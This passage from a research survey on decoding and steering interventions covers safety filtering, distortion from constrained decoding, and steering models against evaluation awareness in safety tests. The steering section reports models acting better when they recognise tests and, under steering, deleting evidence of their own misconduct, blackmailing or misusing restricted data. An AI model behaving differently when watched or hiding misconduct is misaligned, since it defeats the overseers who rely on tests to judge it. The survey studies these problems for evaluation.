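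Backtracking also adds many steps. With perfect scores, deleting a token has the same weight as all the options for adding one combined, so half of VGB's moves go backwards. For an answer of $H$ tokens, the number of steps grows with $H^3$, or with $H^2$ in an improved version. Ignoring constants, a 100-token answer would take 10,000 to a million steps instead of 100.

In the experiments, VGB stopped at the first complete answer it reached, which is faster but can skew the distribution. It still came closer to the target than ordinary value-guided sampling on the three-letter task with a trained scorer, and its advantage grew with length. On a bracket-matching task with a small trained model, no tested setting of two common methods beat it on both accuracy and variety. When Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from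 92.2 to 69.8, with no clear difference in variety or in the types of object used. GPT-4o-mini also rated sentences written without the letter "e" as more coherent when they were produced with VGB than with simple masking.

None of these tests involved safety, and the language models were tiny. Later work extends the idea to other kinds of generator. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that can fill in a sequence in any order, and finds that it still converges quickly when the intermediate scores have substantial errors. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to models that generate continuous data by removing noise. Larger scoring errors slowed that version but left its final accuracy about the same. Several methods without this kind of correction still produced a distorted mix of outputs.

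### Intervening only when an answer looks risky

Einbinder and colleagues propose value-filtered decoding, which intervenes only when a token looks dangerous. A small network reads the model's activations and estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The system draws a token from the model and accepts it if the estimate for that token is at least a threshold $c$. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if none does. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities.

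With a perfect scorer, this can only raise the expected safety of an answer. Einbinder and colleagues also bound the chance of a needless intervention, meaning one on an answer that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt to which the model responds safely with probability $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{intervention}\mid\text{safe answer}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The proof uses the odds that an answer will turn out unsafe. Among answers that end safely, the expected value of these odds after the next token equals their current value, so the chance that they ever reach $k$ times their starting value is at most $1/k$. If $p$ is 90%, the odds start at 1 to 9. A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, which is 21 times higher, so the filter disturbs at most 4.8% of safe answers, however long they are. But if $p$ is 10%, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

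A learned scorer can violate this bound, so the researchers set the threshold from data. They collect safe answers, record the lowest score each one reaches, and set $c$ so that at most a chosen share of them would have fallen below it. The guarantee holds for any scorer, as long as the prompts in use resemble those in the sample. A poor scorer requires a lower threshold, which gives less protection.

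The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that includes many harmful requests. Without the filter, 84% of answers were safe.

| Allowed rate of needless interventions | Answers left unchanged | Judged safe | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

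The mildest setting made no measurable difference to safety. Cutting unsafe answers from 16% to 6.5% meant changing more than half of all answers, including many that were already safe. Helpfulness also fell, but the drop was within the margin of error and partly intended, since the judge counted refusals of harmful requests as unhelpful. Filtering can also make an answer less safe. In one example, the model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail without the filter but began to describe one with it.

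The three rival methods, including ARGS, changed every answer. At similar levels of safety, filtered answers stayed closer in meaning to the original model's. On two datasets, the filtered answers were about as helpful as the rivals' or somewhat more helpful, and on the third they were no more helpful.

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a filter tolerates scoring errors better than Controlled Decoding, which multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the token's score. If scores are off by up to 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 10, Controlled Decoding can shift up to 46 percentage points of probability to the wrong tokens at a single step. With the same errors, a filter misjudges only tokens whose true value is within 0.1 of the threshold, but it admits or bans those tokens completely.

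To test this, they added random noise to the scores. The filter was safer than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it had also been safer on all three datasets before they added any noise. On one dataset, the highest noise level lowered the filter's safety rate from 93.5% to 87.5% but left Controlled Decoding's unchanged at 79.5%. The experiment therefore suggests that the filter is safer at these settings, but not that it is less sensitive to noise. Controlled Decoding ran with a $\lambda$ of 0.2, which can change the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%, so noise in the scores had little influence.

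## Do hard constraints on output distort what the model would have said?

Constrained decoding can distort what a model would have said because it usually checks whether the next token is allowed without considering what text is likely to follow it. The model may then start with text whose natural continuations the constraint forbids. The harm to the answer depends largely on how often the model would otherwise write something forbidden. Several methods remove much of the distortion, and the fastest adds almost nothing to the running time.

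### Masking is not the same as conditioning

Suppose a model opens its answers with A or B equally often, and forbidden text follows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. A developer could let the model write freely and discard every answer that contains forbidden text. Out of 100 answers, 5 of the 50 that open with A would remain, along with 45 of the 50 that open with B, so 10% of the remaining answers would open with A. Statisticians call this conditioning, and it keeps the allowed answers in the same proportions to one another as when the model writes freely.

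Constrained decoding normally masks forbidden tokens one step at a time. If A and B are both legal openings and a model would normally open with A half the time, it still does so under the mask. The mask acts only when forbidden text is about to begin, and by then the model can't go back and open with B. If nine in ten answers that open with A would have included forbidden text, the mask forces the model to continue those answers differently.

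Let $\alpha_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to legal tokens at step $t$. The mask divides each legal token's probability by $\alpha_t$, so for a complete legal answer $y$ the two methods give

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}, \qquad P_{\text{cond}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z}$$

where $P(y)$ is the original probability and $Z$ is the share of free answers that obey the rule. Conditioning raises every legal answer by the same factor. Masking gives the biggest boost to answers that passed through points where the model most wanted to break the rule. If the rule matters at only one step in the example, conditioning doubles the probability of every legal answer, but masking multiplies answers that open with A by 10 and answers that open with B by 1.1. Exact conditioning would instead weight each token by the chance that a legal answer follows it, as *Attention Meets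 Reachability* derives, which is the value function of the previous section with legality as the goal.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the total change by summing $-\ln\alpha_t$ over the steps. In the example, this averages 1.20 nats. But even perfect conditioning moves the model 0.69 nats from its original distribution, because half of the model's answers were illegal. Only the remaining 0.51 nats come from masking.

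Even a very simple rule can cause a large error. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that allows 00000 and any five-digit string of 0s and 1s that starts with 1. A model with no preference between the digits should write each of the 17 allowed strings equally often, but with masking it writes 00000 half the time.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model had to name the function that computes a matrix's rank in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It gave 57% of its probability to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19% to the replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask let the model begin with "matrix" because `matrix_power` is legal. After "matrix_", the model gave 99.6% of its probability to "rank". The mask then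 removed that option, which raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.2% to 57.7%.

Masking distorts the output most when the model is nearly certain of the forbidden continuation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model first picks A or B with equal probability, and the rule forbids AA. Even if the model would follow A with B only once in 10,000 times, masking produces AB half the time.

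### Token misalignment

A mask can also interfere with text that the grammar allows. Models often have a single token for several characters, such as a space followed by a quotation mark, and these may belong to different symbols of the grammar. A simple checker that handles one symbol at a time rejects such a token, even though its characters are allowed. The model then has to split the text into unusual tokens or change the spacing. The result may look ordinary to a reader but be off-distribution for the model, which processes tokens rather than characters.

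Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, asked Mistral 7B to solve 400 problems from GSM8K and write its reasoning and answers in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. Accuracy was 41.5% without a mask and 30.8% with a simple mask that rejected tokens spanning several symbols. Their own method, DOMINO, works out in advance which symbols each token can span, and accepts every token that keeps the text legal. Accuracy with DOMINO was 41.8%, about one more problem solved than without a mask. A version that looked only one symbol further ahead than the simple mask scored 10%, lower than the simple mask itself.

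Some tools insert the fixed parts of a format directly instead of having the model generate them, which can also force an unnatural split into tokens. On the same problems, one such tool scored 34.5% with a fixed template and 40.3% when it let the model choose the spacing. Perplexity did not reflect the loss, at 1.62 for the fixed template and 1.64 for free writing.

DOMINO still masks one step at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of bad openings. But if the system always picks the most likely token, DOMINO leaves an already legal answer unchanged.

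### Restoring the model's own proportions

Discarding illegal answers keeps the legal ones in exactly the proportions the model gave them, but it can take a very long time. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to write test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 obeyed the required grammar. Longer answers take more attempts. If each token has an independent 5% chance of breaking the rule, a legal answer of 200 tokens takes about 28,500 attempts on average.

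Park and colleagues introduced a more efficient approach, grammar-aligned decoding, in 2024. Their algorithm, ASAp, records each dead end and subtracts its probability from the openings that led to it. Later attempts choose those openings less often, and the proportions eventually become correct, though this can take thousands of samples. On the database task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the right distribution than samples from plain masking.

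Their alternative is Markov-chain sampling. The system writes a masked answer $y$, then repeatedly proposes a replacement $y'$, also written with the mask. If it writes each replacement from scratch, the probability of accepting it simplifies to

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\prod_t \alpha_t(y')}{\prod_t \alpha_t(y)}\right)$$

In the example with A and B, the system always accepts a change from A to B but accepts a change from B to A only one time in nine. The share of answers that open with A falls from 50% to 28% after one step and 11% after five. Every intermediate answer satisfies the constraint, so a developer can stop at any point.

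In tests on small formal-language problems, ten steps cut the measured divergence to about a fifth of the level under masking when the system wrote each replacement from scratch, and to a little under half when it kept part of the old answer. These factors are approximate because the measure includes an unknown constant. The ten steps require up to ten extra generations per answer.

AdapTrack backtracks within a single answer. When `matrix_rank` turns out to be illegal, it calculates that the opening "matrix" should have had a probability of 0.55% instead of 60.46%. It therefore keeps that opening with a probability of 0.91% and otherwise deletes it and picks another. The proof that this preserves the model's relative probabilities covers only the answers explored so far, because the method can't account for dead ends it hasn't reached.

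Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on functions that had been given longer names in a new version of a library, so the name the model was most likely to write was often illegal. With AdapTrack, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B named the right function in 54.9% of cases, compared with 18.4% under masking. On real code from GitHub, the figures were 49.3% and 35.6%. In the renamed-function tests, AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking did when the short names were still legal, and about 60% more often when they weren't. A backtracking limit of two to eight tokens was enough for most of the benefit.

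Melcer and colleagues' method, approximately aligned decoding, also backtracks when the model generates forbidden text, usually to a recent point where the model had more than one likely next token. They asked Mistral 7B to do five simple writing tasks without using a particular vowel. Four AI researchers each rated 25 texts without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Quality (1–5) | Respects the intent of the ban (1–3) | Model calls per token |
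|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

The unconstrained model used the banned letter every time. ASAp scored badly mainly because it reached the limit of 2,000 model calls after writing a few words. The gap of about one point between masking and approximately aligned decoding is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each method had only 25 texts, each rated once.

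SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, avoids both repeated attempts and backtracking. It trains a very small model to estimate the chance that a legal answer will follow each token. The small model's inputs are the token itself and the states of the parser and the lexer, which a masking tool already tracks. The lexer groups characters into the symbols that the parser reads. For each grammar, training uses 1,000 unconstrained answers, and fitting the model takes at most five minutes.

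On 14 grammars for logical expressions, the simpler of two full versions of SHIM diverged from the correct distribution by an average of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for masking. It did at least as well as masking on 12 of the 14. It took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues think it was faster than masking because it avoided long detours. Results were mixed on four database queries, and masking came closest to the correct distribution on the only query that joined two tables. With the full database grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce one answer.

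### When distortion makes the answer worse

All these methods are designed to reproduce the model's own probabilities for legal answers, which improves the output only if the model gives better answers higher probability. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used their test files for fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs to find bugs. With Markov-chain sampling, the tests reached up to 33.7% of the database program's branches, compared with 28.3% without it. But of the three versions of Markov-chain sampling, the one furthest from the correct distribution reached the most branches.

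Distortion may also make little practical difference if the model rarely breaks the rule. Melcer and colleagues used a checker that stopped StarCoder2 15B from calling functions that don't exist. Across a whole programming benchmark, the model solved 30.6% of tasks without the checker, 30.8% with masking and 31.6% with approximately aligned decoding. Most of the model's programs contained no forbidden call, and for those all three methods produced the same text.

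A constraint itself can cause more harm than the way a system enforces it. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript, a programming language whose types can be checked before a program runs. Their constraint was meant to allow only programs that pass this check, but it was incomplete, meaning it also rejected some valid programs, such as those that call a function before defining it.

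The models nearly always solved more problems without masking. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one problem set without masking and 72.3% with it. In a typical failure, Gemma 2 2B began a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined afterwards. The mask blocked the name partway through, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that checks for invalid numbers. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution sent the model into a loop. The mask would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that this model wrote without it.

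Li, Rahili and Zhao also link distortion to endless repetition, which they observed more often in smaller models. They note that a penalty on repeated tokens addresses the repetition but not the distortion.

Part of the loss in the TypeScript study may come from the tool. Li and colleagues fixed several bugs before testing AdapTrack with the same type constraint, and they restarted runs that got stuck instead of counting them as failures. On four models, masking did about as well as unconstrained generation on the first attempt at one standard problem set, and better when the model had several attempts. AdapTrack usually did better still, but neither it nor exact conditioning could recover valid programs that the constraint rejected.

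Biagiola and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of enforcing it. They used TOML, a simple format for settings files, because they could write a complete grammar for it. They then removed optional features from the grammar one at a time. The table gives the share of files that exactly matched the reference.

| Rule | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 Coder Next 80B |
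|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors without it. Forbidding comments changed nothing, presumably because the models seldom wrote any. Forbidding a single space that has no effect on a file's meaning reduced the largest model's score almost to zero. Most of those failures were runs that exceeded a 60-second limit, so a longer limit might have raised the score. Oddly, forbidding every optional space harmed two of the models less than forbidding one. Token misalignment may have contributed, since a space and an equals sign often form a single token.

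An incomplete rule is the easier problem to fix when a developer can extend it. Where that is impractical, training the model under the constraint, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does, may narrow the gap.

### Do format rules harm reasoning?

Researchers also disagree about whether a model reasons worse when it must answer in a fixed format. Tam and colleagues started the dispute in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which compared masking, written format instructions, and a two-step method in which the model answers in ordinary language and then converts the answer to the required format. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a 2025 survey, describes the results as mixed, since fixed formats often lowered reasoning scores but some models did best in JSON. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), stricter format rules caused larger declines.

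Later work challenged the idea that the format itself was responsible. *Capacity, Not Format* cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so other differences between the prompts may have produced some of the earlier results. In its own experiments, the same prompting technique made no difference to strong models but severely harmed weaker ones, which suggests that the effect depends on the strength of the model.

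*The Format Tax* (2026) gives more support to the original concern, but it traces nearly all the harm to asking for a format in the prompt. Doing so lowered reasoning and writing performance in every open-weight model tested, while recent closed models were mostly unaffected. Adding a mask made little further difference. The GSM8K experiment by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is consistent with this, since a mask aligned with the model's tokens did not reduce accuracy. All their runs asked for JSON, so their comparison couldn't measure any accuracy lost to the request itself.

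These findings are compatible if a format request takes up some of a weaker model's capacity, or leads it to write out less of its reasoning, while a well-built mask mostly enforces a format the model was already likely to follow. A poorly aligned mask is a separate source of harm, and in studies that use one, that harm could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

The most effective remedy in *The Format Tax* was to separate reasoning from formatting. The model either answered freely and reformatted its answer in a second pass, or reasoned at length before giving a structured answer. Both methods recovered most of the lost accuracy, which rewording the prompt did not do. Their success suggests that the format had hindered the model's reasoning without removing the underlying ability.

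### Safety constraints

Nearly all of these measurements concern the syntax of programs, database queries and data formats. A grammar defines exactly which texts are legal, but a rule that identifies dangerous advice is much harder to write. Anand and colleagues' masks for software agents are closer to a safety measure, but their tests measured whether agents completed tasks within the rules, not how far the masks distorted the agents' other choices.

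The vowel ban is the closest test of a ban on words, and Melcer and colleagues mention blocking profanity and leaked personal data as possible uses. Under masking, the model often evaded the ban by dropping letters or using Cyrillic characters that look like the banned one. Asked for a history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", it wrote "computionl modeles". A model under a ban on dangerous terms might similarly misspell them and still convey the same content.

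Bad openings could also affect safety. Suppose A in the earlier example begins a compliant reply to a dangerous request and B begins a refusal. Conditioning would make the model refuse 90% of the time, while masking would make it begin to comply half the time and then have to work around the ban. None of these studies tested this case.

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) measures toxicity under a softer constraint. Its method pairs the language model with a simpler one that predicts how toxic the rest of the text is likely to be, and uses that prediction to reweight each token. On GPT-2, the maximum toxicity score fell from 0.254 to 0.015, with about the same fluency and variety. On Qwen2-VL, a newer model that also processes images, it fell only from 0.249 to 0.188, and perplexity rose.

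A developer can avoid distorting a refusal by fixing its full wording in advance. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) considers a system in which a separate model labels each request, and the decoder must write that fixed refusal whenever the label is "harmful". It proves that this system gives the same outputs as one that blocks the requests with that label. The constraint therefore adds no errors, but a harmless request wrongly labelled "harmful" always gets a refusal, and a harmful request that the labelling model misses gets the language model's ordinary answer.

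## Can a steered model be trusted in a safety test?

A steered model's behaviour in a safety test can be evidence about the unsteered model, but the result needs several further checks. In an experiment where researchers already knew how the model behaved in ordinary use, steering made it behave the same way in the test. Steering has also sometimes increased misbehaviour in models whose true behaviour is unknown. In one replication, though, a vector about where someone put a book had as large an effect as a vector about being tested.

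### Why evaluators steer models

Many safety tests put a model in an invented scenario and record whether it does something harmful. A model that recognises the scenario as a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Sometimes the model writes that it is probably being tested, but the recognition can also show up only in its activations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers reading the activations of Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from real ones.

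Evaluation awareness has already made some results unusable. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for a similar reason.

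Evaluators subtract a vector that represents being tested from the model's activations, hoping the model will then act as it does in ordinary use. If the steered model misbehaves, it may have behaved well before only because it recognised the test. But the steering itself may also have caused the misbehaviour, since vectors meant to change other behaviours often make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

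### An experiment with a known answer

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently under evaluation so that they could check what steering revealed. They chose to have it write type hints, which are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. They first trained the model on documents stating that it writes type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means it is being tested. They then reinforced type hints in test settings through expert iteration, which trains a model on selected examples of its own output. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment.

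Steering suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it write code during a test as it would in deployment. Hua and colleagues built the steering vector from the original model, before training taught it to link tests with type hints, so the vector can't encode that link. An evaluator with a real model is in a similar position, because nobody knows in advance which behaviours depend on the test.

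The experiment supports the method for a harmless coding habit. Refusing to help with a crime may depend on more of the model's computation, and steering could disturb that refusal in ways that counting type hints wouldn't reveal.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used another model that behaves differently under evaluation, in this case by producing a marker. Steering vectors worked less well than prompts. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on every dataset. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because someone can still test a deployed model. A prompt avoids abnormal activations, but it works only if the model treats the statement as true.

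### Anthropic's tests on Claude

Anthropic has steered several of its models to reduce evaluation awareness and published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany them. The first such report was the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similar tests appear in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use. The table covers honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and audits, in which another model probes for misbehaviour over many turns.

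| Model and test | Effect of suppressing awareness | Effect of random or unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, honeypots | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9%, depending on the vector | No misaligned actions |
| Opus 4.6, audits | One of four vectors moderately increased misbehaviour | Much smaller than that vector's effect |
| Mythos Preview (early version), audits | All three vectors moderately increased misbehaviour | Smaller or not significant |

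Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 verbalised evaluation awareness on over 80% of the 100 honeypot prompts. Anthropic subtracted features for concepts such as suspicious content and living in a simulation. It also subtracted vectors made from contrasting descriptions, such as an assistant being tested and an assistant having a conversation. Every vector reduced verbalised awareness. With most vectors, the model took misaligned actions on 0–5% of prompts.

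Ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced awareness less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the chosen features did more than disturb the model. The control is weaker for the contrastive vectors, because Anthropic didn't equalise their lengths.

Anthropic also points out that the steered model did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts. But with only 100 prompts, a measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4–15%. Sonnet 4 also ran without steering, so its rate may have been lower than it would be in ordinary use.

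The effect depended on the scenario. Steering produced one or a few misaligned actions on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, up from none, but it produced none on a test about financial crimes. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement during training but not all of it.

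Individual transcripts aren't enough to establish whether the steered behaviour is normal. In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. It refused emphatically when unsteered. When Anthropic subtracted a vector representing testing as opposed to conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without writing any reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model in a mode where it takes every action the scenario prompts, or may have degraded its reasoning. But in another steered run, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while writing that this violated the policy. It could still state the rule it was breaking, so confusion is a less likely explanation for that run.

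Anthropic found some support in responses generated without steering. It collected 1,000 of these from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the awareness features predicted whether the model behaved well, but only slightly better than chance, so it explains little of the variation in behaviour.

For Opus 4.6, the testing-versus-conversation vector was again the effective one. It mainly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Two of the other vectors came from system prompts that Hua and colleagues had used and had much smaller effects. Prompts that yield an effective vector for one model may therefore not do so for another.

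Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes stayed near zero in Opus 4.6 under every steering vector. This is only limited reassurance, because the model may still have recognised the tests. In the blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated statements that the model was being tested, but a tool that describes activations in words still detected awareness in a fairly high share of responses. That share may be an overestimate, because a response counted as aware if any of 50 sampled tokens suggested awareness.

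Anthropic chose roughly the highest steering strength that kept broken output negligible, so these tests ran close to the point where steering visibly damages the model. For Sonnet 4.5, it had to use a lower strength in multi-turn audits than in honeypots, which fits the evidence that damage can build up over a conversation. Opus 4.6 kept its accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, but such scores can stay stable even when a model's longer answers deteriorate badly.

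Anthropic argued that its contrastive vectors for Sonnet 4.5 were unlikely to carry ethical content, because the sentences used to make them didn't mention good or bad behaviour. That argument doesn't apply to one of the vectors for Mythos Preview, which came from prompts about agents that behave differently when nobody is watching.

Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 adds steering against grader awareness, a model's recognition that something is scoring its work. This steering changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 assessed hidden awareness by translating activations into text rather than by steering. In some cases, an early version of the model internally represented a scenario as a fake test of refusal and complied anyway, so recognising a test evidently doesn't always make a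 model behave better.

### When unrelated vectors change the result

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated the steering method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, using a blackmail scenario. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that unrelated vectors changed the blackmail rate about as much as vectors for evaluation awareness. One of the unrelated vectors came from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often wrote that it was being tested.

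Reversing the vector reversed the effect, so the result probably depends on the vector's content. The difference between the two sentences may overlap with the model's representation of being tested. In that case, the book vector would be accidentally changing the model's awareness of being tested, and its effect would support the idea that this awareness reduces blackmail. Or the difference may overlap with something that affects blackmail directly, and a vector built to suppress awareness could have the same overlap.

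Opus 4.6 had reacted much less to similar controls, such as a pair of sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station. GLM-5 may have been closer to changing its decision, so that small interventions were enough. The summary gives no exact rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. According to the summary, stronger steering also sometimes reversed an effect instead of increasing it. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but advises caution about safety claims based on them.

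*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) examines whether steering affects refusal directly. Intervening on selected neurons partly restored the refusals that steering had removed, while verbalised awareness remained suppressed. Some of the lost refusals therefore don't seem to result from lost awareness alone. But awareness and refusal aren't fully separate, because the same neurons carry information about both.

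Other studies suggest that evaluation awareness takes more than one form. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model with features for sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming did. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* compared steering towards an automated grader with steering towards a human evaluator. In scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, the model behaved worse when steered towards the automated grader and better when steered towards the human evaluator. In a blackmail scenario, steering towards the automated grader made the model behave slightly better, and steering towards the human evaluator had no effect.

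A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to the model thinking that a test is measuring its capabilities. The GLM-5 team also tried vectors that changed the test's apparent purpose, and early results suggested that these were at least as effective as vectors that suppressed awareness.

Suppressing test awareness doesn't always increase misbehaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppression left measured self-preservation bias nearly unchanged in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, whereas steering towards awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. But only 0.8% of the unsteered responses contained words that signal awareness, so there may have been little to suppress. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect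 of test awareness on safety differs between models, so a result from one may not hold for another.

### Could steering stop working?

The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the useful range of steering strengths may shrink as models improve. Weak steering may have no lasting effect because the model recovers, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did when McKenzie and colleagues steered it off topic. Strong steering makes the model incoherent. If the minimum strength needed for a lasting effect rises to the level that causes incoherence, no useful strength remains.

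A small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models illustrates the argument. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while a steering vector pushed them towards answering "owl". The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. Two more questions, tested on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

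Critics replied that the experiment used the simplest kind of steering, and that better vectors or steering at more layers might work. One critic reported no clear limit with a different method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. The essay's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, and accepts that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague inference about being tested. But if each new model needs a better method, evaluators can't rely on the current one to keep working. The results so far for Opus 4.6 are evidence that steering isn't about to fail, because it greatly reduced verbalised awareness without visibly breaking the output.

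Models might also learn to detect the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors and the concepts they represented, and the best model detected 95.5% of injections. Developers seldom steer models against evaluation awareness in ordinary use, so a model that noticed the steering could take it as a sign of a test, which would defeat the purpose. But these models were trained specifically to detect steering, and detecting a vector doesn't by itself change how a model behaves.

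*Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* suggests that models may detect steering through features that respond to a disturbance in the activations, while other features determine whether the model reports it. Random vectors and noise can trigger detection too. Optimising the steering vector so that it doesn't activate these features might prevent detection.

### What a steered test needs

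An evaluator first needs to show that steering works on a model whose behaviour in ordinary use is known. Hua and colleagues did this, though a behaviour closer to the one being tested would be better. The evaluator then needs to check both the activations and the text of the model under test to confirm that its awareness of being tested has fallen. If it hasn't, good behaviour under steering is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

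The test also needs many unrelated vectors as controls, matched in strength and applied in both directions. If a vector for evaluation awareness were no different in kind from $k$ controls, it would still have the largest effect with probability $1/(k+1)$. That probability is 9% with ten controls and 5% with 19. Researchers who try several awareness vectors and report only the strongest would need more controls.

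Evaluators should test the steered model's ability on tasks of the same kind and length as the safety test. They should also report how many broken transcripts they discard. Anthropic excluded such transcripts for Sonnet 4.5, which is reasonable for judging intent, but a high number would be a reason to doubt the remaining transcripts.

A further check is to steer the model on comparable prompts that it already treats as real. There is little evaluation awareness to remove there, so any change in behaviour must come mostly from other effects of the vector. If $m$ is the rate of misbehaviour, the part due to recognising the test is roughly

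$$\left(m_{\text{test}}^{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{test}}\right) - \left(m_{\text{real}}^{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{real}}\right)$$

If steering raised misbehaviour from 0% to 8% in the test and from 1% to 4% on the real prompts, about 5 of the 8 points would come from recognising the test. This assumes that the vector's other effects are equally large in both settings.

The comparison would also help with a difficulty Anthropic raises for Opus 4.6, which is that the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a situation is a test, including in real use. If so, steering would remove a protection that users normally have and make the model look more dangerous in the test than it is. However, suitable prompts are hard to find. Anthropic detected hidden evaluation awareness in only about 0.3% of Mythos Preview's turns in real coding sessions, but ordinary coding work rarely gives a model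 the chance to blackmail someone.

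## Can interventions be designed to keep the model within its normal range?

Developers can design interventions that disturb a model less, and in most tests these designs preserved more fluency or ability than a fixed intervention did. Some act only on activations that look wrong, or mainly on the first few tokens. Others train the model to work under the intervention, or select from text that the model wrote. Researchers have tested few of these designs in long conversations, and where they also tried prompting or fine-tuning, those methods sometimes worked as well or better.

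### Capping activations

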